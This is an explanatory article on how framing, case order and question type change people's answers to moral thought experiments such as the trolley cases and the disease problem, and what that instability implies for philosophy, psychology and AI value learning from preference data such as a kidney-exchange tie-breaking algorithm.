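# Moral thought experiments as evidence of human values: framing effects and stability

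## What is a moral thought experiment, and how are values inferred from the answers?

In a moral thought experiment, someone reads or hears a description of an invented case and makes a moral judgement, which is a view that an act or outcome is right, wrong, better or worse. The case may involve a runaway trolley, one kidney and two patients who need it, or two possible worlds with populations of different sizes. Philosophers have long used such cases to test moral principles. Psychologists present them to thousands of people at a time to study how moral judgement works, and some AI designers now collect the answers, hoping to build software whose decisions fit what people care about.

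All of these people assume that an answer is evidence of something beyond the questionnaire. That assumption is open to doubt, because the same person may answer differently when the wording changes, when other cases come first, or on another day. How much this inconsistency matters depends on what the answer is used for.

### Switch and Footbridge

The best-known cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five people, but the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a large man, and can save them only by pushing the man into the trolley's path.

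In both cases, one person dies and five live if the bystander acts. Someone who accepts the sacrifice in Switch but rejects it in Footbridge must therefore be responding to something other than the number of deaths. Switch isolates the question of whether one may cause a death as a side effect of a rescue, since the rescue would have worked just as well if the side track had been empty. Footbridge adds two features at once. The man's body is the means of saving the five, and the bystander has to use physical force on him.

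A variant called Loop partly separates the two. The trolley goes onto a side track and hits a worker whose body stops it before it can reach the five, so the rescue depends on the victim but nobody pushes anyone. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put all three cases to 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Averaged across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The order is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the visitors chose to take part and the researchers estimate that about a third were young, college-educated men.

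### Three uses of an answer

A philosopher may take the judgment that it would be wrong to push the man as evidence about morality itself, and the trolley cases began that way. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two cases. The driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workmen and towards one. A judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one and that most people would be appalled at the judge. The doctrine of double effect offers one explanation, that it is sometimes permissible to bring about a harm one foresees, though it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot came to prefer a different explanation, based on the duties involved. The driver must injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge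 would injure one person in order to help others, and the duty not to injure people is in general stricter than the duty to help them.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die by replacing the trolley's driver with a bystander. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so the principle implies that he may not throw the switch. Thomson felt that he may, so she rejected the principle. She proposed that he may throw the switch because he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning a trolley meets this condition, but shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if the trolley then misses him.

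In an argument of this kind, verdicts serve roughly as observations do in science, and the argument is only as good as the verdicts. Thomson reported that everyone she had asked about Footbridge thought the push impermissible. In Awad and colleagues' data, about half of the visitors chose the push. The questions differed a little, since Thomson asked what would be permissible and the visitors judged what the man on the bridge should do, and neither group represents the public. Still, a theorist who relies on Thomson's verdict can't assume that everyone shares it, and even if everyone did, they might all be mistaken.

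A psychologist can use the same answer as evidence about how people think, without taking a view on whether it is correct. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, collected data from 27,502 people in 45 countries and separately varied the features that Footbridge combines. In each of three broad cultural groups, people rated the sacrifice 0.6 to 1.1 points less acceptable on a nine-point scale when the agent had to use personal force. The evidence that force matters more when the victim's death is also the means of rescue was strong in the Western group but inconclusive in the other two once the researchers had applied all their exclusion rules. Those rules removed about four fifths of the sample, often because people already knew the trolley problem. Bago and colleagues also warn against inferring a moral theory from an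 answer. Psychologists often call the choice to save the greater number "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but a person can make that choice without holding the theory.

That warning matters most to anyone who wants to know what a particular person values. This is the aim of value learning, in which an AI system infers human values from human behaviour, choices or statements. A common method is preference elicitation, which means asking people structured questions, often choices between two options, to model what they prefer. But a refusal to push the man in Footbridge has several possible explanations. It might come from a conviction that nobody may use another person as a tool, or from a revulsion at shoving someone, which the person would not defend as a moral reason. The person may also doubt that a body would stop a trolley,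 or may not want to look callous; Awad and colleagues cite research in which people who endorsed such sacrifices seemed less trustworthy to others. These explanations all predict the same answer in Footbridge, but they can predict different answers in other cases. If the bystander could drop the man through a trapdoor by pressing a button, someone who only recoils from shoving might well press it, but someone who objects to using people would not.

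Sensitivity to wording therefore has different consequences depending on how the answers are used. If a change of wording turns a "no" into a "yes", the psychologist can report the change as a finding, while the philosopher has to decide which answer to trust, if either. A learning system that received only one of the two answers will treat it as a value, and its data will not show that the other wording would have produced the opposite answer.

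### From answers to a model

An early system for turning people's answers into decisions was built for kidney exchanges, in which patients who have willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors with each other. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Several sets often tie, for instance when two patients need the same donor's kidney and the total is the same whichever of them gets it. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the moral judgements of people recruited online to break such ties.

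The researchers began by asking 100 people to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age as acceptable 80 times, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Having dependents was fourth with 18, and the researchers dropped it and everything below it. They acknowledge that the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

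They then gave each of the three remaining attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before being diagnosed, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people saw every pair once and chose who should get the kidney, for 8,092 choices in all. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem was chosen in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission was chosen in 6.4%.

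To turn choices into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons. It gives every option a score and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one option over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is 1/2. If A's score is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

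Freedman and colleagues wrote the model in an equivalent form, with a positive strength p for each patient and a probability of p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The score in the formula above is the logarithm of that strength. If we take logarithms of their estimates and set the most favoured patient at zero, an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer scores about −1.4, one who drinks heavily −2.3, and one who is 70 years old −2.7. These differences act as weights on the features. If the weights simply added up, a patient with all three disadvantages would score −6.4. The direct estimate is −5.9, so addition is a fair approximation here. They also fitted a version that calculates a patient's score from weighted attributes, but used the direct estimates in their simulations.

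The top patient's estimated strength is more than four times that of the runner-up, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving the top patient four times as important. The gap reflects how rarely respondents chose against the top patient. The scores also don't show why some respondents did. A 73% majority for A could arise if 73 of every 100 people would always choose A and the other 27 would always choose B, or if all 100 waver. Each respondent saw each pair only once, so the data cannot separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

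The researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses, from the solutions that reach that number, the one whose patients have the highest total score. The researchers had not asked respondents to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another, so they thought it inappropriate to let the scores decide such trade-offs.

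The weights had large effects even as a tie-breaker. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard and modified algorithms both matched about 61.7% of patient-donor pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient about equally, while the modified one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the estimated weights with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results barely changed. So for this system, errors in the size of the gaps between weights would do little harm, but errors in the ranking could change who gets a kidney. Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

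### What the inference assumes

Inferring that people value what A has because they chose A requires several assumptions, and a model can fit its data well even when they are false. One is that the person would give the same answer tomorrow. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers almost always survey each participant only once, so they cannot check this. In the paper's own repeated surveys, some answers changed. Researchers also assume that an equivalent wording would have produced the same answer, and that another type of question, such as rating each patient instead of choosing between two, would support the same conclusion. Finally, they assume that the answer reflects something the person values, rather than a guess at what the researcher wants to hear or a quick way to get through 28 similar screens.

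The form of the model also adds assumptions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and found that ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Someone might ignore a patient's drinking up to some level and count it heavily above that. A model that gives every additional drink the same weight would misdescribe this person, even if they applied their rule consistently. Twenty interviews can't establish how common such rules are, but they show that a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean the respondent was careless.

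A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by a change in presentation that makes no moral difference to the case. "Five of the six will live" and "one of the six will die" describe the same outcome, so if switching from one to the other alters the judgement, that is a framing effect. Other examples are harder to classify, because someone has to decide whether the change makes a moral difference. Thomson thought that the extra stretch of track in Loop could not matter much morally, although some people felt uncomfortable about it. On that view, the nine-point drop from Switch to Loop looks close to a framing effect. Someone who thinks it matters whether a victim is the means of a rescue will instead see the drop as people responding to a good reason.

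Boerstler and colleagues measure response stability, or how consistently a person answers the same question, by presenting a case repeatedly and calculating the share of times the person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. With two options, the lowest possible stability is 50%. Validity, by contrast, is whether an answer measures what the researcher takes it to measure, which here is the person's values.

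A measurement can be stable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning. If the reading also changes when the owner moves the scale from tiles to carpet, that resembles a framing effect, since the owner's weight has not changed. A scale whose readings vary widely may still be right on average, although no single reading deserves much trust. The owner can discover the three-kilogram error by weighing an object of known weight. Nobody has an agreed standard of that kind for a person's moral values, so researchers have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether different questions about the same value get matching answers and whether people stand by an answer after thinking about it.

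## How much do wording and order change the answers?

One test is to describe the same outcome in two ways and see whether people judge it alike. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, did this using what researchers now call the disease problem. The United States expects an unusual disease to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that under programme A "200 people will be saved", while programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group, of 155, read the same introduction, but the outcomes were described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while programme D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

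If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so A and C are the same programme described differently, as are B and D. The gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600, so every programme saves 200 people on average. The choice therefore depends on whether one prefers a certain result or a gamble. Either preference may be reasonable, but someone who prefers certainty in one version should prefer it in the other. But 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the second.

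Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and each further life adds less to the felt gain or loss than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people then counts for 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 counts for a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the sure option looks better. When the options are described as deaths, losing 400 people counts for 20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts for 16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. The theory also holds that people give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which gives sure outcomes even more relative weight.

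Tversky and Kahneman also saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) put a British version to 98 people online, and 66% chose the sure option with the "saved" wording, compared with 20% with the "die" wording.

### Saving and killing in trolley cases

The disease problem involves a gamble, so a change in people's appetite for risk could account for the whole effect. Trolley cases involve no gamble, but Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* that wording strongly influenced answers to them too. Half of the participants read dilemmas phrased in terms of killing, and the other half read the same dilemmas phrased in terms of saving. In Switch, people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the text presented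 it as saving the five than when it presented it as killing the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014) points out in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that both groups knew five people would live and one would die.

Demaree-Cotton nevertheless leaves this study and the disease problem out of her survey of the evidence, because people who say which programme they favour, or what someone should do, may have practical considerations in mind as well as moral ones. She suspects that such questions produce larger framing effects than explicitly moral questions do. The choice of moral vocabulary also affects the answers. In the online study *Wording effects in moral judgments*, participants judged 15 short stories and were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Some of that difference presumably arises because the words differ in meaning.

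### What came before

An order effect is a change in judgement about a case caused by the cases that came before it, when the wording of the case stays the same. Petrinovich and O'Neill tested three series of dilemmas, each in two orders. They reported that order affected judgements in the series built from a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in the other two.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed those data case by case. In one of the supposedly unaffected series, people rated their agreement with throwing the switch on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which a healthy person dies so that five patients can live. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. In the all-trolley series, ratings of Switch again varied with the order, while ratings of pushing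 a man off a bridge did not. Each comparison rests on about 60 people, and picking out single cases after the fact makes a chance finding more likely.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) used only Switch and Footbridge. Order changed judgments of Switch but made little difference to judgments of Footbridge. Throwing the switch was morally acceptable to 94% of people who judged Switch first and 78% of those who judged Footbridge first. The share who thought it obligatory was 34% in the first group and 11% in the second. Pushing the man was acceptable to 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

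Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with five trolley cases, each only slightly different from the next. One group started with Switch, the case people find easiest to accept, and ended with Footbridge, the hardest. The other group saw the cases in reverse order. When Switch came first, 32% said the agent should not turn the trolley, and when it came last, 68% did. For Footbridge the figures were 76% and 80%. Answers to the three cases in between shifted by 28 to 40 percentage points.

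These differences are large, but only 25 people saw each order. The change in Switch was from 8 people to 17, and with groups this small, an observed gap of 36 points is compatible with a true gap of about 10 to about 62 points. The direction of the effect agrees with the earlier studies, but its size is much less certain.

Order also changes answers to Loop, enough to reverse the majority view. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2012) presented Loop after either ordinary Switch or a case in which a button slides a platform with a bystander on it into the trolley's path. In Demaree-Cotton's tabulation, 34% of participants who had just read Switch denied that redirecting the trolley in Loop was permissible, compared with 56% of those who had read the other case. Thomson introduced Loop as a variation on Switch, so readers who come to it that way see it in the order that makes it look more acceptable.

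Order also affects judgments about more everyday situations. Haidt and Baron (1996), whose results Demaree-Cotton also tabulates, asked people to rate how immoral it was for a man to lie to a buyer about a defect in his used car when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend.

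Lanteri and colleagues think that order changes answers to Switch but not to Footbridge because the two cases engage different kinds of thinking. The thought of pushing someone off a bridge triggers an immediate emotional refusal, which earlier cases do little to change, whereas people reason their way to an answer about the switch and can take a previous answer into account. Lanteri and colleagues also cite the philosopher Peter Unger, who suggested that people adjust later answers to fit earlier ones because they want to appear consistent.

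A wish for consistency can't fully explain the asymmetry, since it should work in both directions. People who have just approved of sacrificing one person in Switch should feel some pressure to approve of the push, but there is little sign of it in these data. Wiegmann and colleagues propose a narrower rule. People carry a judgement over to the next case when the first judgement was strongly negative, they would otherwise have accepted the second act, and the two cases seem alike in morally relevant ways. The last condition would explain why small steps between cases produced a larger shift than the single jump from Footbridge to Switch in Lanteri and colleagues' study. But the rule mostly describes the asymmetry, leaving it unclear why disapproval should carry over more than approval.

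Some people may also learn something from the earlier case. Footbridge makes it vivid that the person who dies has a claim not to be sacrificed, and someone who notices this may then apply it to the man on the side track. Their answer to the second case may be better as a result. Group percentages can't separate people who reconsidered in this way from people who simply stuck to the answer they had just given.

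### The average effect

Single experiments like these are a poor guide to how large framing effects usually are, because striking results are the ones that get published and included in literature surveys. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled the published research on valence framing, in which the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss. From 3,613 articles they kept 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They did not examine order effects.

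They express each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the average answers of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The average effect was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) for between-subjects designs, in which different people see the different wordings. It was 0.67 for the much rarer within-subjects designs, in which each person sees both. The second figure doesn't show that framing is stronger within a person, because the formula divides by a different quantity in each design. Researchers also disagree about what a difference between groups implies about any one individual. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) set out to study this in *Moral framing effects within subjects* by showing the same people both versions.

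A value of d is easier to picture as percentages. A standard conversion multiplies it by π/√3, about 1.81, to get the difference in log-odds between the two groups:

log-odds difference ≈ 1.81 × d

An average published framing effect (d = 0.50) would turn an even split into about 61% in favour under one wording and 39% under the other. A d of 0.50 corresponds to a difference of about 0.91 in log-odds. Half of that difference goes to each side of the even split, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.45)) is about 0.61.

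The published average is almost certainly too high. In a complete literature, small studies scatter widely but evenly around the average. McDonald and colleagues found that the small studies with weak effects were largely missing. They also found a conspicuous line of results right at the threshold of statistical significance, and they suspect that journals' choices or researchers' flexible analyses produced it. They corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical studies to the thin side of the scatter until the two sides match. It added 93 studies, more than a quarter of the resulting total, and the average fell to 0.22, which corresponds to about 55% against 45%.

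The correction assumes that the scatter is lopsided because studies are missing. If small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as sharper contrasts in wording, the method would correct too much. The figure of 0.22 is best read as a rough estimate of the average effect after discounting the smallest studies, and 0.50 as a generous upper bound.

The effects also varied widely around the average. About 80% of the variation between results was due to something other than sampling chance. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of that variation implies that the true effect in individual settings, before any correction for missing studies, could plausibly range from slightly below zero to above 1. They looked for features that would explain the differences and found few. The average effect was 0.51 for matters of life and death and 0.43 for other matters, a gap small enough to be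 chance. Students were no more susceptible than other people, and online experiments gave the same average as in-person ones.

The scenario was the only feature that mattered. The average effect was 0.55 in studies that used the original disease problem and 0.46 in all others. Of 243 comparisons, 116 used the original problem and 91 used a modified version, with a different number of lives or a different catastrophe, which gave almost the same average as the original. Only 36 came from other moral scenarios. If every comparison counted equally, those 36 would have to average roughly 0.3 to bring the combined figure down to 0.46. This calculation is crude, because the real analysis gives more weight to precise studies. Still, about 85% of the evidence on "moral judgements" in this meta-analysis comes from one problem and its variants, and the effect may well be weaker in other scenarios.

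Applying the same conversion in reverse puts the individual experiments on a common scale. In each row, the first percentage is for the first condition named.

| Comparison | Answer counted | Percentages | Gap in points | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, lives saved or lost, 1981 | Chose the sure option | 72 and 22 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Disease problem, lives saved or lost, British repeat | Chose the sure option | 66 and 20 | 46 | 1.1 |
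| Switch before or after Footbridge | Acceptable to turn the trolley | 94 and 78 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Switch first or last of five cases | Should not turn the trolley | 32 and 68 | 36 | 0.8 |
| Loop after Switch or after the platform case | Not permissible to turn the trolley | 34 and 56 | 22 | 0.5 |
| Average published valence effect | Even split assumed | 61 and 39 | 22 | 0.5 |
| The same, corrected for missing studies | Even split assumed | 55 and 45 | 10 | 0.2 |

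The 1981 experiment that made framing famous found a much larger effect than average, even compared with later uses of the same problem, whose average effect would give a split of about 62% against 38%. An effect of 0.2 reverses a majority only when opinion is already close to evenly divided, so reversals are less routine than someone who has read only about the 1981 result would expect.

In the two Switch rows, a 16-point change near the top of the scale and a 36-point change around the middle give the same d, because a view that almost everyone holds is harder to shift. None of the rows for single experiments is corrected for selective publication, so the order effects in the table may be inflated too.

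### Do the two wordings mean the same?

All of this assumes that the wordings are equivalent. McDonald and colleagues included a study only if both versions had the same expected value, but they acknowledge that critics, including Sher and McKenzie (2006) and Mandel (2014), have debated whether logically equivalent descriptions convey the same information to a reader.

In ordinary speech a number is often a minimum. Someone who has 25 dollars can truthfully say "I have 20 dollars." A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will, since the option doesn't mention the other 400, and might take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, programme A saves more people on average than the gamble, and programme C loses more. The majorities, who chose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second, would then have chosen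 sensibly and consistently.

Tversky and Kahneman tell people in the introduction to the problem to assume that the estimates are exact, so a reader who notices this has no reason to read the numbers as "at least" that many. It is unclear whether most readers do notice. The options are also described unevenly, because the gamble is presented with both possible results, while the sure option is presented with only the number saved or only the number who die.

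In his version of the problem, Andow asked people, after they had chosen a programme, whether the 400 people whom the sure programme would fail to help counted against it. With the "die" wording, 92% agreed that the 400 deaths counted against the programme. With the "saved" wording, 74% agreed that 400 people not being saved did. Judgements about the gamble's possible results didn't differ reliably between the versions. Andow takes this as a hint, which needs more research, that the "saved" wording makes people less inclined to hold the deaths against the sure option, and that attitudes to risk may matter less than Tversky and Kahneman supposed. The framing difference remained even though the question mentioned the other 400 people, which is evidence against the idea that people merely lacked that information. But the result also fits the explanation that some readers understood "at least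 200", because they might reject the premise that 400 would go unsaved, which would also lower the "saved" figure.

Another version of the objection is that a speaker's wording hints at what they recommend. A health official who wants people to support a programme will talk about the 200 people it saves, and one who opposes it will talk about the 400 who die. Listeners who have learned this can reasonably take the wording as advice. The same goes for trolley cases, where people use "killing" for acts they condemn. On this view, respondents are asking why the speaker chose those words, as they would in any conversation. But a questionnaire about an invented disease has no informed adviser behind it, so respondents who take the hint are still letting their view of the programmes depend on something that tells them nothing about the programmes.

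Some supposed framing effects seem to reflect morally relevant differences between the cases. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), a study in Demaree-Cotton's table, found that 90% of people thought it permissible for "John" to sacrifice one person for five in Switch, while 65% thought so when the text said "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is morally irrelevant. People know a good deal about their own motives, their likely feelings afterwards and their ability to carry out the act, and they know nothing about John. This objection is weaker for order effects because the wording of the case stays the same, though an earlier case may still suggest to people what the researcher is interested in.

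McDonald and colleagues reply to the critics that truly equivalent frames still reveal unreliability. That is correct, but it leaves open how many of the frames in their 146 experiments are equivalent, and equal expected value on a literal reading can't settle that. The critics' objection only partly helps someone who wants to infer values from answers. If respondents heard "at least 200", they were reasonable, but a researcher who recorded a preference about exactly 200 was wrong about which question they had answered.

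### Verdicts and reasons

Nearly all of these studies ask for a verdict on an act. Some philosophers think we should not look to such verdicts for secure moral knowledge. W. D. Ross held that it is self-evident which facts count for or against an act, such as that it would break a promise or injure someone, but that nobody can be certain how those facts balance out in a particular case. If he was right, people's judgements about which facts are morally relevant might stay stable even when their verdicts change.

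Andow tested the effects of wording and order in several experiments with British residents. After reading a trolley case, people rated how much they agreed that the death of an innocent bystander counts against the act, and that preventing five deaths counts in its favour. Changing the agent from "Abigail" to "you" made no detectable difference, but the order of the cases had some effect. In the experiment with the most carefully worded question, 93% agreed that saving five people was at least one moral reason to push the button in Switch when that case came first, compared with 75% when it followed Footbridge. Andow fairly describes the order effects across his experiments as mostly small and not consistently significant, but this 18-point drop is about as large as the one Lanteri and colleagues found for verdicts.

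The amount of disagreement was more surprising than the framing effects. Depending on the experiment, between 6% and 40% of people rejected statements that Ross's followers regard as obvious. About one in five said that a death, or the saving of lives, was morally relevant in one case but not in another that also involved it. Andow still tentatively concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who think that judgements about relevance are badly unstable.

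Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many of these people had answered a different question. Someone who thinks the man should not be pushed may refuse to agree that anything "counts in favour" of pushing him, because agreement sounds like approval. Dabbagh reran two of the experiments with the original wording and with a revised one. In the revised version, people first said what the agent should do, so they could give their verdict separately. They then read an explanation and judged each consideration "evaluated on its own", answering only "agree" or "disagree".

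Agreement rose from 70% to 90% in the first experiment, with 427 participants, and from 66% to 87% in the second, with 399. Apparent contradictions between cases fell from 23% to 10% in the first experiment. In that experiment, 89% of participants correctly answered a simple puzzle about which of three people is the shortest, so 90% agreement is about as high as a survey of this kind can be expected to reach.

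The order effect also went away with the revised wording. With the original wording, 91% of those who saw Switch first agreed that saving the five counted in favour of pushing the button, compared with 62% of those who saw Footbridge first. With the revised wording, the figures were 95% and 93%. Answers to Footbridge also varied with order under the original wording, which they hardly ever do when people are asked for verdicts. When Footbridge came first, 48% agreed that saving five counted in favour of the push, compared with 69% when it came second. With the revised wording, that difference shrank to two points.

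The two experiments establish that misunderstanding a question can look like a moral disagreement or an order effect. Whether good wording removes order effects is still unclear, because Dabbagh changed several things at once and nobody can tell which change made the difference. The revised statements are also leading. They call the bystander's death "a negative aspect" of the act before adding that it counts against doing it, and a person in a hurry may simply agree. There may be a ceiling effect too, since answers that are already nearly unanimous have little room to move.

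Steady answers about which reasons matter are of limited use for predicting or making decisions. Almost everyone in Dabbagh's revised experiments could agree that one death counts against pushing the man and five rescues count in favour, whatever they thought he deserved in the end. But Freedman and colleagues' kidney algorithm required a measure of how much a patient's age should count compared with the patient's drinking, which a list of agreed considerations does not provide.

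## Does the type of question change which act looks worse?

Researchers can measure how much weight someone gives to a consideration by asking them to choose between two acts, rate each act on a scale, or state how many lives an act would have to save before it was right. Psychologists and economists expect a rational person to satisfy procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should put the same options in the same order. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to weighing two objects, where the same one turns out heavier whether someone puts them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighs each separately.

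People's preferences often depend on the type of question they are asked. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered visitors to a Las Vegas casino a choice between two bets. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

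Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit this finding but reproduced it. According to Slovic, others eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who answer trolley questions inconsistently don't get this kind of correction.

### Killing directly and killing indirectly

In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in sacrificial dilemmas, using six studies with 719 participants. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. The direct killing is more brutal but saves more lives, so the comparison shows which feature matters more.

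People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act without seeing the other (separate evaluation), but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw both acts together (joint evaluation). This reversal occurred both between groups and within the same people.

The other two reversals involve matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make the two acts equally right. Suppose a story describes killing someone indirectly to save five people, and asks how many people a direct killing would have to save to be just as right. Someone who writes "40" must think that killing directly to save 100 is better than killing indirectly to save five, because 100 is more than 40, while someone who writes "500" must think it is worse. Preferences inferred this way favoured the direct killing more often than either people's choices or their ratings did.

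The research poster *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for an earlier write-up of the project. The study used six pairs of stories in which the direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved five. Higher ratings meant more right. In separate evaluation, the average rating was 0.13 for the direct killing and 1.32 for the indirect one. In joint evaluation, it was 0.59 for the direct killing and 0.50 for the indirect one.

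The change in the gap is statistically reliable, but "reversal" overstates it. The gap shrank from about 0.4 standard deviations in separate evaluation, a small to medium effect, to about 0.03 in joint evaluation, so seeing the acts together made people rate them as practically equal.

The direct killing came out ahead in every task, but by a much larger margin in matching. People chose it as more right in 60% of the story pairs, while the numbers they wrote in the matching task implied that preference in 92%. In a separate comparison, ratings favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs and matching in 93%.

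Individuals did change sides, though. In one study, 134 undergraduates did a matching task in one session and a choice or rating task in another, about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing in 86% of pairs when matching and 53% when choosing or rating, a difference of two of the six stories for the average student. Ordinary changes of mind over two weeks should go in both directions, so they can't easily explain such a one-sided shift.

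In another experiment on the poster, one group judged whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50, and on average they agreed in 4.0 of six stories. The other group had to say how many lives would make the killing right, and on average their answers implied that 50 was enough in 5.6 of the six. The second question presupposes that some number would be enough. A person who thinks no number would justify the killing cannot truthfully give one, and if they give one anyway, the researcher will record a trade-off that they reject.

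### Why the ranking changes

The evaluability hypothesis, from research on consumer choice, offers an explanation for the difference between separate and joint evaluation. It holds that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Saving five people sounds like a great good on its own, and so does saving 100. Killing someone with one's own hands is horrifying even without a comparison. People judging each act separately would then give the brutality its full weight and the number of lives too little, while joint evaluation makes it obvious that 100 is twenty times as many as five. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that much of the evidence for unstable preferences comes from people's difficulty in judging absolute values.

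Joint evaluation leads some people, but not everyone, to count lives. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) compared Switch with a version of Footbridge in which a switch drops the man off the bridge, so the agent doesn't have to push him. When people see the cases separately, most accept the sacrifice in Switch and reject it in Footbridge, which fits the doctrine of double effect. When people considered both cases together, they tended to stop distinguishing between a death as a means and a death as a side effect. Some favoured acting in both cases because it saves more lives, and others favoured acting in neither because it does harm.

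The evaluability hypothesis also can't explain the matching results. People who choose between the two acts see both numbers of lives and can compare 100 with five, yet they favour the direct killing less often than people who do matching, who see only one of the numbers and have to supply the other. Slovic describes two other ideas that might help:

- According to the prominence hypothesis, people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they match, because "it is better on what matters most" is an easy reason to give for a choice.
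- According to the scale compatibility hypothesis, a feature counts for more when the answer is in the same units. Prices draw attention to the money in a bet, and a question that asks for a number of lives would draw attention to lives.

The prominence hypothesis and scale compatibility both predict the difference between choice and matching, if people regard the manner of killing as the more important feature. Their predictions differ for ratings. Slovic groups rating scales with matching, so the prominence hypothesis suggests that ratings should also favour the direct killing more than choices do. In Landy and colleagues' two-session experiment, ratings and choices gave almost identical results, 52% and 54%. This fits scale compatibility better, because matching was the only one of the three tasks that people answered with a number of lives.

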